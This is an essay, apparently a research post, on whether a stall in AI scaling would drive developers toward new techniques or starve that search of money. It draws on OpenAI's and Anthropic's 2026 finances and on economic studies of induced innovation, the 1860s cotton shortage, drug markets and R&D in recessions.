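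In samples of 1,000 papers, research involving companies was less diverse than other research on every measure. It was also more influential, averaging 26 citations per paper against 14 for the rest. But the organisations with the narrowest research included Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, although the estimates for individual organisations were very uncertain. Smaller universities seemed to preserve more variety, so some alternatives to the present method may be in places with little money to develop them.

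This study's data end in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so it covers none of the rush that Chollet and Sutskever describe. Its topics also include medical scans, advertising and ethics, so a field could lose diversity without losing any techniques, or drop a promising technique while its range of applications grew. The results are consistent with lock-in, but they don't show that companies caused the narrowing or that the field had too few ideas left.

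### How much of this would survive a stall

Most of the evidence for lock-in describes what developers do while scaling works. Shah and colleagues make their claim about weak incentives conditional on scaling continuing to work. After a stall, managers who had avoided research because its results were uncertain would face uncertainty about larger training runs too.

Sutskever himself doesn't think developers are stuck with scaling. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and said the field was back in the age of research, "just with big computers". His account therefore supports both sides, since companies that crowded into scaling because it paid should have much less reason to stay once it stops paying.

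The earlier example of the neglected technique gives the same result. If a stall raises the technique's chance of replacing the present method from 10 to 30 per cent, the developer's expected benefit rises from 6 to 18. This is more than the cost of 10, so the developer now funds the work.

People who believe in lock-in can reply that a stall can make developers willing to change methods after years of neglect have left no alternative ready. If nobody has worked on the technique for years, its experts may have moved to other fields, and its software may no longer run on current machines. Suppose that reviving it now costs 25 instead of 10. The developer's expected benefit of 18 is again too small, although the world's expected benefit has risen to 90.

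Neglect would also weaken the argument that developers can find a successor by trying many proposals. In the earlier example, ten independent proposals with a 10 per cent chance each gave a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. If years of narrow research leave the ten in only four families, and all members of a family succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 34 per cent. Variety also matters because, as Klinger and colleagues observe, important advances often combine ideas from different traditions. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, for example, joined deep reinforcement learning to older tree-search methods.

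Secrecy makes the shortage worse. Mike Knoop, who runs the ARC contest with Chollet, pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that open publication had given the field the transformer, but that the reports on GPT-4 and Gemini had left out the technical details. Sutskever similarly told Patel that he had many opinions about why people learn from so much less data than models do, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. After a stall, several developers might each have to rediscover the same dead ends.

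Shah and colleagues also claim that no mature alternative shows nearly as much promise as the current paradigm, and they say they don't know of a nascent one either. They admit that this isn't decisive, because there have been many paradigm shifts in the past and they can't know everything that researchers are working on. Their claim is also narrower than it seems, because they define the current paradigm broadly enough to include a new architecture trained on large amounts of data. There could be several good candidates to replace the transformer even if learning and search as a whole had no rivals.

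The size of the field is the strongest answer to the worry about too few ideas. If Chollet is roughly right that the number of people in AI has grown a thousandfold since 2015 or 2016, and if only 1 per cent of them now work on real alternatives, that is still ten times as many people as the whole field had then. Klinger and colleagues accept that some of their measures, which use shares of research, may understate the range of ideas in a growing field. It is less certain whether developers would notice research on alternatives and could make it work at scale within months.

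### Whether existing computers would suit a successor

Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, assumes that a leading developer could quickly give a new technique all the computing power it needed. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, gives a reason to doubt this. In her terms, a research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that doesn't suit the hardware can look like a failure, and she argues that this has delayed progress in computer science before. She expects the problem to grow as chips become more specialised, because departing from established ideas will cost more.

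*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this concern to generative AI. It warns that developers might keep improving transformers because existing chips suit them, and neglect text diffusion, in which a model repeatedly refines a whole passage instead of writing it word by word. The paper doesn't measure this effect. Text diffusion is also a fairly small departure from the present method, since many diffusion models for text use transformer networks and run on the same GPUs.

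How well a new technique would run on GPUs depends on the kind of calculation it needs. GPUs are fast because they do many similar calculations at once, especially multiplying large grids of numbers. A new training stage, and most new designs for large neural networks, would use GPUs much as current methods do. A technique that relied on long sequences of steps that each depend on the one before, or on irregular searches through memory, might leave most of each chip idle. Its inventors might first have to rework it to suit GPUs, which could take years.

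A technique that fits existing hardware poorly could still be viable, because developers now own so much computing power. If the largest training runs keep growing about fourfold a year, a technique that ran at a tenth of the normal efficiency would set a developer back about 20 months in scale. At a hundredth of the efficiency, the setback would be a little over three years. Either would be expensive, but the developer would still have far more computing power than researchers had when they invented the transformer.

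Sutskever thinks researchers can test a new idea with much less computing power. He told Patel that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, used two GPUs, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. He estimated that those 64 chips from 2017 would equal about two of today's. In his view, a developer would need its largest machines to build the best possible system, but not to show that the idea behind it works.

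Patel objected that the transformer became famous only after researchers had validated it with more and more computation, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a company with 50 ideas could tell which was the next transformer without computers as large as its rivals'. Research on image recognition shows why this is hard. Shah and colleagues report that transformers overtook the older convolutional networks at this task only when researchers pretrained them on far more than the one million images in ImageNet, a standard collection. Anyone who had compared the two on ImageNet alone would have chosen the wrong one. Developers who tested many proposals quickly could make the same mistake, so they would need to give the promising ones substantial computing power before rejecting them.

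Researchers can also change the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they anticipate new kinds of chip and write algorithms for them before the chips are widely available, which would help to create a market. Its example is chips designed for sparse networks, in which most connections are zero and can be skipped. But the paper also notes that the reigning paradigm influences which tools people develop. This is a particular problem after a stall, because a chipmaker would want orders before designing a chip for an unproven technique, while developers would want to see the technique work at scale before ordering any. A technique that already runs tolerably on GPUs avoids that delay, so developers are likely to find and adopt one of those first, even if another would eventually work better.

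## The case that a stall would cut off the money

Some people think financial pressure won't lead developers to new techniques, because developers would need money to search for them and a stall would cut that money off. Investors and lenders supply much of it because they expect fast growth, and a stall would end that expectation. The usual precedents are the AI winters, when disappointed funders sharply cut their support.

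### How a stall would reach the budget

Shareholders pay for future profits, so a company can lose much of its value while its current sales hold up. In the simplest formula, which assumes that profit grows at a steady rate for ever,

value = P / (r − g),

where P is next year's profit, r is the yearly return that investors demand, and g is the growth rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 10 and r is 10 per cent. If investors expect growth of 6 per cent, the company is worth 250. If they lower their forecast to 2 per cent, it is worth 125, although next year's profit is still 10. To raise the same sum by selling new shares, the company must now give up about twice as large a part of itself.

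AI developers depend on expected growth even more than this imaginary company. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in its latest financing, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. That is about 25 times its annualised revenue, which is its recent sales scaled up to a full year. OpenAI loses money, so the valuation depends on profits that investors expect later.

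A stall would damage credit at the same time, because AI companies finance one another. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes this "circular financing." In a typical deal, a cloud company invests in an AI developer that promises to buy computing from it. Vamvakidis and Wu reviewed 14 such deals since 2023 and found about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue.

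Suppose a developer in one of these deals releases a disappointing model and lowers its sales forecast. Its shares fall, so the cloud company's stake is worth less. The cloud company can no longer count on the promised purchases, and loans that relied on those purchases become riskier. Both companies then find it harder to raise money.

The IMF was less worried about this in October 2025, when its then chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that a correction need not spread through the financial system because investors had financed the boom mainly with equity. Borrowing has since grown. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, now issue a tenth of the world's new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1 per cent in 2024. Investors have borrowed too.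 The Swedish site Realtid, in *IMF*, gives the example of the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which lost money on heavily leveraged AI investments in July 2026. Its lenders demanded more collateral and it had to sell. Forced sales like these can push falling prices down further.

A market correction could also happen without a stall. The IMF sees growing evidence that AI capabilities may need less investment than expected. That would hurt anyone who had lent money for data centres but help a small company looking for a new technique.

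### How long the cash lasts

A company's runway is the time it can operate before its cash runs out at its present rate of loss. A hypothetical developer has 60 in cash and 50 in yearly revenue. It has committed to pay 50 a year for computing and has other yearly costs of 30, so it loses 30 a year and has a runway of two years. If 10 of the other costs is search spending, cutting it reduces the yearly loss to 20 and extends the runway to three years.

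| | Revenue | Committed computing | Search | Remaining costs | Yearly loss | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady revenue, search continues | 50 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 2 years |
| Steady revenue, no search | 50 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 3 years |
| Revenue falls, search continues | 40 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 1.5 years |
| Revenue falls, no search | 40 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 2 years |

The search for new techniques is an obvious thing for a developer short of money to cut. The developer can't get out of its computing contracts, and most of its other spending keeps current customers paying, while the search may bring in nothing for years. The financial pressure that is supposed to encourage the search can therefore make it the first thing the developer cuts.

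But the extra year has little value unless something changes during it. If the developer keeps searching, it does 20 units of research in two years and has some chance of ending its losses. If it stops, it has to hope that customers return or that someone else finds a new technique and publishes it, and nobody will be left to find one if every developer stops searching.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

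OpenAI and Anthropic are the leading developers most exposed to this danger. The figures in the table are unaudited, as quarterly figures of this kind usually are. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays OpenAI's results from press accounts of a presentation to investors. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) summarises Anthropic's results from the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO).

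| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $10.9 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Annualised revenue | about $50 billion (end of November) | about $68 billion (third quarter × 4) |
| Funds at the end of September | more than $130 billion "on its balance sheet" | $146.6 billion, including an available credit line |
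| Spending commitments | about $750 billion by the end of the decade | $895.4 billion, running to 2045 |
| Share listing | planned for 2027 | November 2026, raising $81 billion |

OpenAI depends more on new money. According to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), citing The Information, the company will burn about $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80 per cent more than it forecast in February, and another $40 billion in 2027. It had raised only $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking from investors.

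The forecast that OpenAI will use up $40 billion in 2027 assumes that its revenue will triple to about $105 billion. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and spending went ahead as planned, OpenAI would use up $95 billion that year. The $130 billion, if it were all cash, would then last about 16 months instead of more than three years. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because OpenAI would save money by serving fewer customers than planned. On the other hand, if it paid its computing commitments in equal instalments from 2027 to 2030, they would come to almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its present revenue. The actual payments are unlikely to be equal, and OpenAI may be able to renegotiate some of them.

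Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook. People familiar with the matter blamed the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the top two models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, so a developer's sales can stall even while its models are improving.

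On the day that report appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sent staff a memo telling them to weigh a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it and to plan around six months instead of two years, because "two years is an eternity in AI" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*). A technique that took two years to reach customers would be hard to justify under that rule. This is close to what the runway example predicts, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI has cut its search for new techniques. Brockman also promised to continue long-term bets such as drug development and to keep investing in reasoning models, and he gave the scrutiny that comes with a share listing as the reason for the new rule. He argued that revenue helps to pay for research (Mint, 2026, *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*).

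Mint also reports that shares in chipmakers and in companies that rent out AI chips fell sharply after the news about OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic's shares stayed roughly flat, according to NTV. Investors who lose faith in one developer can move their money to a rival, but if a stall affected every developer, they would have nowhere in the industry to move it.

Anthropic's sales almost cover its current costs. Its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 is misleading because $94 billion of it was an accounting charge related to financing agreements, as Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) explains. The share sale strengthened its position further. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned to sell 801 million of the 825 million shares on offer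 itself, so nearly all the money would go to the business rather than to existing shareholders.

Anthropic is vulnerable because its spending commitments are more certain than its revenue. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay according to use, many of whom can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. By contrast, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that about 80 per cent of an earlier $518 billion total of planned spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

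If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, its sales of about $68 billion a year would nearly cover the $70 billion of commitments due in the next 12 months, but would leave nothing for salaries. Its reserves could fill a gap of that size for years. The larger danger would come later, if Anthropic still had to pay for capacity it had ordered for a much bigger business.

### Capacity ordered for growth that comes late

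Dario Amodei described that danger on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic then had annualised revenue of about $10 billion, which had been growing tenfold a year. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But developers have to reserve data centres a year or two in advance, so to meet that demand Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion a year of computing before it knew whether the customers would come. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, there was "no hedge on earth" that could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. Fivefold growth a year would bring in only $250 billion, and even tenfold growth would bankrupt the company if it came a year late.

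Amodei said that Anthropic therefore bought less computing than it would need if the fastest growth continued. He suspected that some rivals had not done the same calculation, though he has an interest in investors seeing his company as the careful one. In his example, AI could be improving as he hoped, only a year late. After a stall, a developer would have less reason to expect the revenue at all.

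He also gave Patel a simplified model of a developer's budget. The developer pays $100 billion a year for computing. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for training and research, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If customers want only $90 billion worth of service, serving them takes $30 billion of computing. The developer then loses $10 billion but has $70 billion of computing for training and research instead of $50 billion. Amodei said a developer that had overestimated demand would have "all the compute for research in the world".

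A stall could leave developers short of cash but with plenty of computers that they had to pay for anyway. A team with a new idea could use those computers for little more than the cost of its salaries, which partly answers the argument that developers would run out of money. The developer might instead rent the spare capacity to others, but fewer customers would want it after a general stall. Idle chips also wouldn't help with an idea that needed different hardware or more researchers than the developer could afford.

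### When debt discourages research, and when it encourages long shots

Economists have shown that debt can change which projects a company's owners want, and in opposite directions. Stewart Myers described one of these effects, now called debt overhang, in 1977. Suppose a developer owes lenders 100, but its assets are worth only 60. Its researchers have a technique that would cost 10 to develop and would reliably add 30 to the company's value. The project would add more value than it costs, but it would raise the company's value only to 90, all of which would go to the lenders. Shareholders who put up the 10 would get nothing back, so they would refuse, as would new investors whose claims ranked behind the old debt.

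Michael Jensen and William Meckling had described the opposite danger in 1976. Suppose the same developer's 60 includes 10 in cash that its managers can still spend. They could bet it on a technique with a 5 per cent chance of bringing in 150. The bet returns 7.5 on average, less than the 10 it costs. But if it works, the company is worth 200, and shareholders keep 100 after repaying the lenders. If it fails, shareholders lose nothing, because their shares were already worthless. Shareholders therefore gain 5 on average and lenders lose 7.5. Economists later called this gambling for resurrection.

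Debt overhang applies when a struggling company has to raise new money for a project whose benefits would mostly go to its existing lenders. Gambling for resurrection applies when the company still controls some cash, its lenders can't stop it from taking risks, and success would repay them with money left over. The search for a new technique is a long shot with a huge possible reward, so a developer close to failure might fund it eagerly if it had cash left. But after a stall, a much larger training run would also be a long shot, and managers who had built their careers on scaling might prefer it.

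Neither theory describes OpenAI or Anthropic today, since investors value each at around $1 trillion or more and both have large reserves. The conditions they describe could arise after a stall, partly because computing commitments can act like debt. If a developer had promised to pay 900 for computing and the market price then fell by 40 per cent, it would be paying 360 more than the capacity was worth. New investors would be reluctant to help it pay that 360. They could instead fund a new company that hired the researchers, so the search for new techniques could continue elsewhere even if a debt overhang stopped it at the original developer.

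### Whether existing products could pay for the search

Developers may not need investors if their present products earn enough, and Anthropic's results suggest that this is possible. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. That was 55 per cent of revenue, down from 201 per cent a year earlier. Kahn gives a higher figure, $9.7 billion, for research computing alone. The two figures can't both be right, but revenue was well above either. The commentator thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in those six months.

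Amodei's explanation of why developers lose money also supports this reply. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described a hypothetical model that cost $1 billion to train last year. This year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns $2 billion over its life. The developer still loses money because it is spending $10 billion this year to train the next model. If scaling stalled, the developer would have no reason to train a model ten times as expensive. It could spend $1 billion a year on keeping its product up to date and have $2 billion left for new techniques, unless it had already ordered the computing power for the larger model.

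Patel objected that a developer that stopped training new models would be profitable for two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, which fits his objection. But customers might prefer new models only because better ones keep arriving. If all developers stalled, no rival would have a much better model to offer, and customers who found Claude useful could keep paying for the version they had.

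How much they would pay is harder to judge. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that AI could transform the economy and still be a financial bubble, because free open models, which anyone can run cheaply, limit what the leading developers can charge. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models are about four months behind. If scaling stopped working for the leaders while open models kept catching up, the open models could match them before the leaders were sure that a stall had begun.

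The price of AI text processing had already fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar data in the same article. So far, demand has grown fast enough to make up for this. One Morningstar analyst thinks even another 90 per cent cut would not shrink total spending if usage kept growing at its present pace, but a stall might slow that growth. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money. Many customers will evidently pay more for a better model, but this doesn't show what they would pay if open models were just as good.

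Amodei expects margins to survive even when spending on training levels off. He compares AI to cloud computing, where three or four companies stay profitable because entering the business takes so much money and skill. Patel answered that a developer's margin depends on how good the alternatives are, so the developer would have to keep improving its methods forever. Patel's argument seems stronger if scaling stalls, because free models let a newcomer skip the most expensive part of entering the business. The leaders would still have advantages in reliability, customer service and access to computing power.

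Even much lower revenue could pay for a serious search for new techniques. A tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue is about $12 billion, an average of $6 billion each. That is about what Patel said companies such as OpenAI were each spending on all their experiments in 2025. But computing suppliers have a prior claim on much of the revenue. They might accept less, particularly Google and Amazon, which own shares in Anthropic and would lose both their investment and a customer if it failed.

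### Companies that can wait

Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of advertising, and Google also has a large cloud business. Anthropic tells investors that substantially all its revenue comes from AI. A company with other profits can fund a search for new techniques through several years of disappointing models without convincing outside investors that success is near. If the search took three years, such a company could still be looking after the hypothetical developer in the runway example had run out of cash.

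In a reply to *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, one commenter argued that a company like Google could survive a crash and choose among the failed developers' researchers and half-finished data centres. He estimated that yearly revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion would be enough for one company to keep building larger training systems until 2030. At the time, OpenAI expected about $20 billion, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have since reached the range he gave. A search for new techniques might need less revenue than the further scaling he was estimating for.

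A parent company that is able to wait may still choose not to. Realtid reports the IMF's finding that hyperscalers' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, is shrinking fast. Google and Meta are seeking outside funding for their data centres, according to Yeni Şafak. A stall would also hurt Google through its customers. Anthropic alone plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, according to thezvi, citing The Wall Street Journal. Google's shareholders might tolerate years of AI research while the rest of the business was growing, but object when the cloud division was losing its largest orders.

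If only one or two rich companies kept looking for new techniques, the search would also be narrower. Researchers from a failed developer could continue their work at Google, but Google's managers would decide which of their ideas to fund. Researchers whose ideas were rejected would have fewer other places to pursue them.

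## What financial pressure does to research in other industries

OpenAI and Anthropic have never had to look for a new technique while running out of money. Companies in other industries have faced similar financial pressure, and researchers have studied whether they then searched more or less widely for new techniques. The findings seem to conflict. For example, a cotton shortage in the 1860s led to a burst of invention, but firms usually cut research in recessions.

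"Financial pressure" can mean that a company's usual way of working becomes more expensive, which makes a replacement more valuable, or that the company is unable to raise money. A stall in scaling could cause both problems at once, but most studies cover only one of them.

### Energy prices and patents

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks proposed that when one input becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Higher wages, for example, encourage labour-saving machines. Economists call this induced innovation. If the idea holds for AI, developers will work harder on techniques that need less computation once extra computation improves their models too little to justify its cost.

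W. E. G. Salter objected to the hypothesis in 1960, arguing that a firm wants to reduce its total costs and has no special reason to save on the input whose price has just risen. If engineers can save a dollar more easily on electricity than on wages, the firm should save on electricity, even after a pay rise.

*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) tested the idea on American energy patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that included two oil crises. Popp calculated each energy technology's yearly share of all patent applications, so that changes affecting patents in every field would cancel out, and compared those shares with energy prices. He also controlled for how much useful knowledge inventors already had, which he estimated from how often later patents cited earlier ones.

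Inventors responded to higher energy prices by filing more energy patents. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003), a later summary, gives a long-run elasticity of 0.354, so a 1 per cent rise in energy prices eventually raises energy patenting by about 0.35 per cent. If prices double, patenting rises by about 28 per cent. The response was far stronger in some technologies, such as solar energy, where Americans filed 10 patents in 1972 and 218 in 1975.

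Popp assumes that inventors predict future prices from past ones, giving each year 0.829 times as much weight as the year after it. The share of the full response that has occurred after n years is then 1 − 0.829ⁿ, which is 17 per cent after one year, 61 per cent after five and 85 per cent after ten. This is quick for industrial research, but much slower than the few months that Alexander expects AI developers to need.

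The first wave of energy patents may have come quickly because inventors already had the ideas. In a draft of the study, Popp (1999) found that patents for new sources of energy, such as solar power, followed current prices especially closely. He suggested companies had taken some of these inventions "off the shelf" once high prices made them worth selling. This supports Alexander's view that a crisis brings out proposals people already have.

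But the wave didn't last as long as the high prices. Solar patents peaked at 367 in 1977 and had fallen to 208 by 1981, when energy prices peaked. The decline began under President Carter, when political support for energy research was at its highest, so Popp doubts that the government's loss of interest caused it. Other inventors were less likely to cite the newer patents, which he takes as evidence that inventors had used up the easier ideas. He also found little response to prices in technologies where research had a poor chance of success.

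Patents are an imperfect measure of the search for new techniques, since most have little commercial value. The burst of invention also did not replace fossil fuels, which still supplied most of America's energy decades later.

*Induced innovation, inventors and the energy transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2023) studies how natural gas prices affect clean-energy patenting, using the shale gas boom, which made gas cheaper in North America than elsewhere. It estimates that if gas prices rose by the cost of the climate damage that burning gas causes, clean-energy patenting would increase by about a third in the medium run. Most of the increase would come from people who already worked on clean energy. If AI is similar, a stall would mainly increase the output of researchers who already work on alternatives, and there would be fewer of them after years of neglect.

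The effect of financial pressure on research may also grow over time. In *Induced Innovation in Critical Mineral Saving Technologies*, Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues (2026) found this for inventions that reduce the need for scarce minerals, especially battery minerals and rare earths. An AI developer that gave up after a year might therefore miss most of the benefit.

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), by Philippe Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, examines car patents from 80 countries. When fuel prices rose, carmakers patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less combustion-engine technology. But a company's past also influenced what it invented next, and those with a long record in combustion engines tended to keep working on them. Financial pressure affected carmakers' research alongside this lock-in, so evidence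 of either one isn't evidence against the other.

### The cotton shortage of the 1860s

The British cotton industry came closer to a stall than the energy industry did, because its usual way of working suddenly failed. *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2014, published in *Econometrica* the next year) studies what happened when the American Civil War interrupted imports from the United States, which had supplied 77 per cent of Britain's raw cotton in 1860. During the war, British output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours.

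India was the only other large supplier, but its cotton was dirtier and had shorter fibres. The seeds were small and clung to the plant, and the machines that removed seeds from American cotton tended to cut the Indian fibres. Mills could use much more Indian cotton only if someone improved the machinery that prepared it for spinning.

Hanlon sorted British patents from 1855 to 1876 into 22 groups of preparation and spinning technology. Three were especially important for Indian cotton: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean compressed fibres; and the parts of carding machines that remove dirt. Before the American Civil War, these three groups made up about 4 to 6 per cent of the patents. Their share rose above 15 per cent during the war and had fallen back to 6 per cent by 1867. By Hanlon's main estimate, the war roughly tripled patenting in the three groups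 relative to the other 19.

With so few groups, chance could produce a misleading result, so Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three technologies. Almost no other set showed such a large increase. The result also narrowly passed a much stricter statistical test. When he counted only patents valuable enough for their owners to pay a renewal fee after three years, the estimated increase was larger but did not pass the stricter test.

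The inventions seem to have worked. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted about 22 per cent of the Indian cotton they used in 1862, but only 15.5 to 17.9 per cent in 1866–68. This estimate assumes that the switch to Indian cotton caused all of the increase in waste at the start of the war.

The simplest improvements came first. Inventors modified existing carding machines within a year, while patents for gins, which were often entirely new machines, didn't peak until 1863 and 1864. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker that had apparently sold no gins before the war, went through four gin designs in four years. It also received orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines that mills already owned. AI developers would probably also try changing their existing systems before building new ones.

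People also had reason to think the change would last. In August 1862, *The Economist* warned that cotton from the South would be scarcer and more expensive for some time and "perhaps for ever", because the war would have badly disrupted farm work and transport there. According to Hanlon, many people also doubted that the South could grow as much cotton without slavery. Inventors who expected American cotton to return within months would have had much less reason to design new gins. Similarly, AI developers who think a stall in scaling is temporary would have less reason to look for new techniques.

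Despite the hardship, mill owners still had money for new equipment and spent heavily on it. Machine makers did much of the inventing and had a new product to sell them, so mill owners didn't have to fund years of research before knowing whether anything would work. AI developers would have to, because each one both invents new techniques and uses them.

### Larger markets for drugs

Drug research is a better comparison in that it is slow, expensive and uncertain. It is hard to tell whether a large market attracts research, because good new drugs also create large markets. Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), avoided this problem by using changes in the age of the American population. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs used by young people shrank and the market for drugs used by middle-aged people grew, regardless of what scientists discovered.

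They compared these changes with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved. When the potential market for a type of drug, calculated from age and income, grew by 1 per cent, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4 per cent, and the number of drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market rose by 4 to 6 per cent. The same 1 per cent growth went with an increase of about 4 per cent in actual sales, so new drugs increased roughly in proportion to sales.

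Companies had a long time to prepare for these changes. Developing a drug typically took 10 to 15 years from research to approval, and Acemoglu and Linn conclude that research responded to changes in the market 10 to 20 years before they happened. AI developers can't predict a stall nearly as well as drug companies can predict how many 50-year-olds there will be in 2040, though they can see the cost of training rising.

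Acemoglu and Linn also give a simple model of research, which is useful here because it includes both the reward for an invention and the cost of money. Let δ be the number of new drugs that a dollar of research produces on average, π the yearly profit from the leading drug of its type, r the yearly return that investors demand, and n the number of new leading drugs per year. The leading drug is worth π/(r + n), because its owner loses the market when a better drug arrives. Companies add research until another dollar of it is worth exactly a dollar, so δπ/(r + n) = 1, and therefore

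n = δπ − r.

Suppose that $1 billion of research produces one new drug on average and the leading drug makes a profit of $200 million a year (invented numbers). If investors demand a 5 per cent return, n is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 new drugs a year, or one about every seven years. If they demand 10 per cent, n falls to 0.10, or one every ten years. Profit would have to rise to $250 million a year to restore the original pace.

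A stall could raise π, the reward for a successor to today's AI systems, because customers would have no other big improvement to wait for. It could also raise r, the cost of money, because investors would be less willing to bet on AI. Research on new techniques would grow only if the higher reward outweighed the higher cost of money. Hicks's hypothesis is about the reward, and the studies of energy, cotton and drugs all describe industries where the reward changed while companies could still pay for research. The model also assumes that anyone willing to pay r can get the money, but lenders sometimes refuse to lend at any interest rate.

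### Research in recessions

There is a good argument that companies should do more research in a slump. Suppose a week of an engineer's time in ordinary production is worth 100 during a boom and 60 during a slump, while a week of her research is worth 80 in either. The company should keep her in production during the boom and move her to research in the slump. Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2007) set out this theory in their lecture slides *Credit Constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment*, and they expect companies that can borrow freely to give long-run investment a larger share of their spending in recessions.

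Spending on research and development (R&D) usually rises in booms and falls in recessions. Ouyang (2007), in *On the Cyclicality of R&D*, found this pattern in 20 American manufacturing industries between 1958 and 1998. She also notes that companies seem to save some improvements, such as reorganising their operations, for recessions. R&D differs because a company has to pay researchers long before it knows whether they will find anything.

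A shortage of credit explains at least part of the fall in R&D in bad times. In *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment*, Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2012) followed 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004, using missed payments to suppliers as a sign that a firm had trouble borrowing. Firms without such trouble did more R&D in bad times, as the theory predicts, while firms with tighter credit did less.

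The difference appeared only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance, or whose firms own few physical assets to offer lenders as security. The constrained firms' R&D fell sharply in recessions but didn't rise in proportion when business improved. In an earlier version of the study, Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2008) also found that larger swings in sales were associated with lower average R&D investment and slower productivity growth in these firms.

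A firm that misses payments may have other problems, such as poor managers or a failing product, so the French results may exaggerate the effect of credit. A shortage of credit also can't fully explain why R&D falls in recessions. *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models* (Barlevy, 2004) points out that R&D falls even at firms that don't appear short of money.

Barlevy (2007) argues in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* that competition leads inventors to put off research until a boom, even when it costs less in a slump. An inventor earns high profits only until rivals catch up, and wants those years to fall in a boom. Suppose, with made-up figures, that rivals catch up after two years. Research costs 50 in a slump and 70 in a boom, and the invention earns 30 a year in a slump and 50 in a boom. The inventor gains 10 by doing the research in the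 slump and 30 by waiting for the boom. Doing it in the slump would be better for society, which will use the invention for decades and would get it at the lower cost.

AI developers might have less reason to delay research during a stall than companies have in the slump Barlevy describes. That slump ends whether or not any particular company invents something, but a stall in AI might continue until someone found a new technique. The first developer to find one would create its own boom. Rivals could still copy the technique quickly, though, so a developer might prefer to let someone else pay for the search.

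All these studies measure how much research companies do, not how widely they search, and the two can move in opposite directions. In *Heterogeneous Innovation over the Business Cycle*, Gustavo Manso, Benjamin Balsmeier and Lee Fleming compared American companies' new patents with the fields in which they had patented before. Companies moved into less familiar fields in downturns and stayed closer to their existing work in booms, especially in industries where sales rise and fall a lot with the economy.

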